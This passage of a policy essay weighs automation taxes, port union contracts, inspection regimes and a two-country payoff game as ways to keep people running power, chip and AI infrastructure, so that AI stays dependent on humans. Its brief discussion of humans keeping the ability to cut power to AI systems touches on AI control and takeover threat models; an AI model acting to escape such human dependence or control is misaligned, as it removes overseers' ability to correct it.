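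A tax on automation generally raises money only when it fails to keep people in work. Suppose a human repair costs $30 and a robot repair costs $10. If each robot repair is taxed at $15, the owner still uses the robot and pays the tax. A $25 tax keeps the technician in work but raises nothing. If the robot's cost later falls to $2, even the $25 tax no longer protects the technician. Governments would have to keep raising the tax as robots improved, or accept that it would raise revenue without protecting jobs.

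A moderate tax may still be justified. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human work comes with income tax, social security contributions and safety rules, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. Some firms may therefore automate a job that a person could do more cheaply if the two were taxed alike.

Governments can also subsidise human upkeep. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025) describes a federal programme that pays for cleaner port equipment only if people operate or maintain it. The Environmental Protection Agency went further and required people to do both, as agency official Goffman (2024) confirmed in a memo. Ports can still buy driverless equipment with their own money, so the condition discourages it without banning it.

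Slowing automation is easier than stopping it. Under the port contract, a terminal that wants new technology must first negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator. The process could take seven months or more, and the arbitrator may approve the technology over the union's objections. This gives workers time to retrain and bargain, but it is much weaker than the veto over robots that Hyundai's union wants.

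### Whether AI companies would wait

Cotra doubts that regulation could delay the automation of the AI production stack by more than a couple of years once AI is capable of it. She notes that AI is not a highly regulated consumer industry and expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment makers to race to automate their own work.

Her argument is strongest for AI companies' own offices and weakest for the grid, where regulators already have a say in most decisions. Railways have wanted smaller crews for years, yet most trains have had two people since the 1990s. Union agreements, state laws and caution are probably the main reasons, since the federal rule is only two years old. The 2026 votes against data centres also suggest that many people would support limits on AI companies. But banning a new data centre does not keep human technicians in the old ones, and a new company without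 unions may never have to negotiate over robots.

Regulation could therefore delay automation by much more than two years in some parts of the stack. But AI will remain dependent on people only if the delay lasts in at least one essential part in every country that could build a complete stack.

### Two countries with the same rule

Suppose countries A and B both require people to run their power stations and chip factories. Each country loses 3 in output and customers by keeping the rule. Each country's rule also makes self-sufficient AI less likely, which is worth 2 to A and 2 to B. If both keep the rule, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A drops it, A gets 2 from B's rule and loses nothing, while B gets 2 − 3 = −1.

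| What the countries do | Payoffs (A, B) if each rule is worth 2 | Payoffs (A, B) if each rule is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Only A drops it | 2, −1 | 4, 1 |
| Only B drops it | −1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Both drop it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When each rule is worth 2, A and B each gain 1 by dropping their own rule, whatever the other does. So both drop their rules and end up with 0, although each would have had 1 if both had kept them.

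Inspections could remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose the payoffs are yearly and each country keeps its rule only as long as it believes the other is keeping its own. Over ten years, honest countries get 10 each. If A cheats and B notices after three years and drops its own rule, A gets 2 a year for three years and then nothing, a total of 6. If B takes six years to notice, A gets 12. A gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than five years.

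That calculation assumes that A's advantage ends when B responds. If A's faster growth gave it a lasting lead worth 1 a year, A would gain overall by cheating, however quickly B caught it. An agreement about AI could easily have this weakness, since a few years of unrestricted automation might produce many more robots and chips. A fixed end date would also weaken an agreement, because neither country would have anything to lose by cheating in the last year.

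The port contract shows what an inspection system might include. The union can demand an audit of new technology by an outside auditor chosen by both sides. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour. Countries have no union that could strike, so they would need another penalty, such as refusing to sell chipmaking equipment to a country that cheats. Inspectors would also find it much easier to count the people in a control room than to tell whether an AI was making the decisions.

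In the right-hand column, no inspections are necessary. Each country gains 4 from its own rule and gives up 3, so it keeps the rule even if the other doesn't. Governments might value their rules this highly if they became convinced that self-sufficient AI would endanger them too. Warnings about the danger could therefore support such an agreement as much as inspectors could.

Ports already compete in this way. By 2015 the cargo levies in the dockworkers' contract had reached $5.10 a ton. The union and employers cut them to 55 cents for Caribbean trade through several southern ports, because the full charge made it hard for shipping companies to compete there. On the West Coast, the Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report* warns that ports that fail to modernise risk losing cargo and jobs to rivals. The association represents employers, who have an interest in saying so, but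 the Caribbean discount suggests that the pressure is real. Harold Daggett, the longshoremen's president, has called for dockworkers around the world to resist automation together (S&P Global 2023), which would prevent any port from gaining an advantage by accepting it first.

Some rules don't need other countries to cooperate. A town's waterworks has no foreign competitors, so the town can pay for monthly practice whatever other countries do. But a chip factory sells worldwide and would lose customers quickly if human operation made its chips much more expensive.

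### Whether the work would be worth keeping

In the earlier example, a town of 1,000 adults owns a food factory in equal shares, and each of the 20 maintainers gets $59,000 a year, including $9,000 as an owner. If robots did the upkeep for $500,000 a year, the town could still pay every other adult $9,000 and give each of the 20 former maintainers $34,000 without their working. A rule that kept them at work would get each of them $25,000 more for a year's labour.

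If the robots' cost fell to $50,000, the former maintainers could have $56,500 each without working. The rule would then get them only $2,500 more, so they would have to work every day for a wage they could mostly have received anyway. This is the best argument for calling preserved upkeep invented toil. Where people own the machines together, the case for reserved jobs weakens as robots get cheaper.

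Jobs that employers don't need can also invite corruption. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that more than 590 people at the Port of New York and New Jersey received over $147 million in outsized salaries, partly for hours when they didn't have to be there. One foreman earned nearly $500,000 and sometimes showed up for as little as eight hours a week. Investigators linked such arrangements to union leaders and organised crime, so they aren't a normal result of protecting jobs. But when the work doesn't matter to the employer, the people who hand out the jobs have a lot of power and little reason to choose the best candidate.

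But a job can give people skill and influence as well as money. The skill is useful if the machines might fail in a way that only people can fix. It will last only if newcomers expect the job to last, because, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, people stop training for work they expect machines to take over. For example, a contract that runs to 2030 offers little security to an apprentice who needs ten years to become an expert.

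A small group of workers can have a lot of influence. The Los Angeles Times' *Port workers could strike as union fails to extend contract* (2026) describes about 250 watchmen who check credentials and patrol terminals at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They make up about 2% of their union's workforce there, but they work at terminals that handle roughly 85% of Long Beach's cargo. Employers had offered to raise their average full-time earnings from more than $170,000 to $198,000. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 21 November, the day the contract was due to expire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026).

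The watchmen had this power because thousands of other dockworkers were expected to honor their picket line. At a port where machines did everything else, the 250 watchmen would have been striking alone. Reserving a few jobs in an otherwise automated economy would therefore give those workers much less influence than a similar number of workers can have today.

Relying on reserved work for influence has a deeper problem. A law can make an owner employ people, but it can't make the owner need them, and Kulveit and colleagues think that need is what makes institutions serve people. The law also lasts only as long as people have enough political power to defend it. While voters have that power, they could use it to protect a dividend instead, and if they lose it, they would probably lose both the dividend and the job.

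People who can cut the power to an AI system have some means of defending a rule that keeps them in the upkeep role, so grid operators and waterworks crews are worth keeping even when machines could do their jobs more cheaply. This doesn't justify keeping millions of people at repairs that robots do better. Most of those who remained could also have other jobs and practise a few days a month, as volunteer firefighters do.
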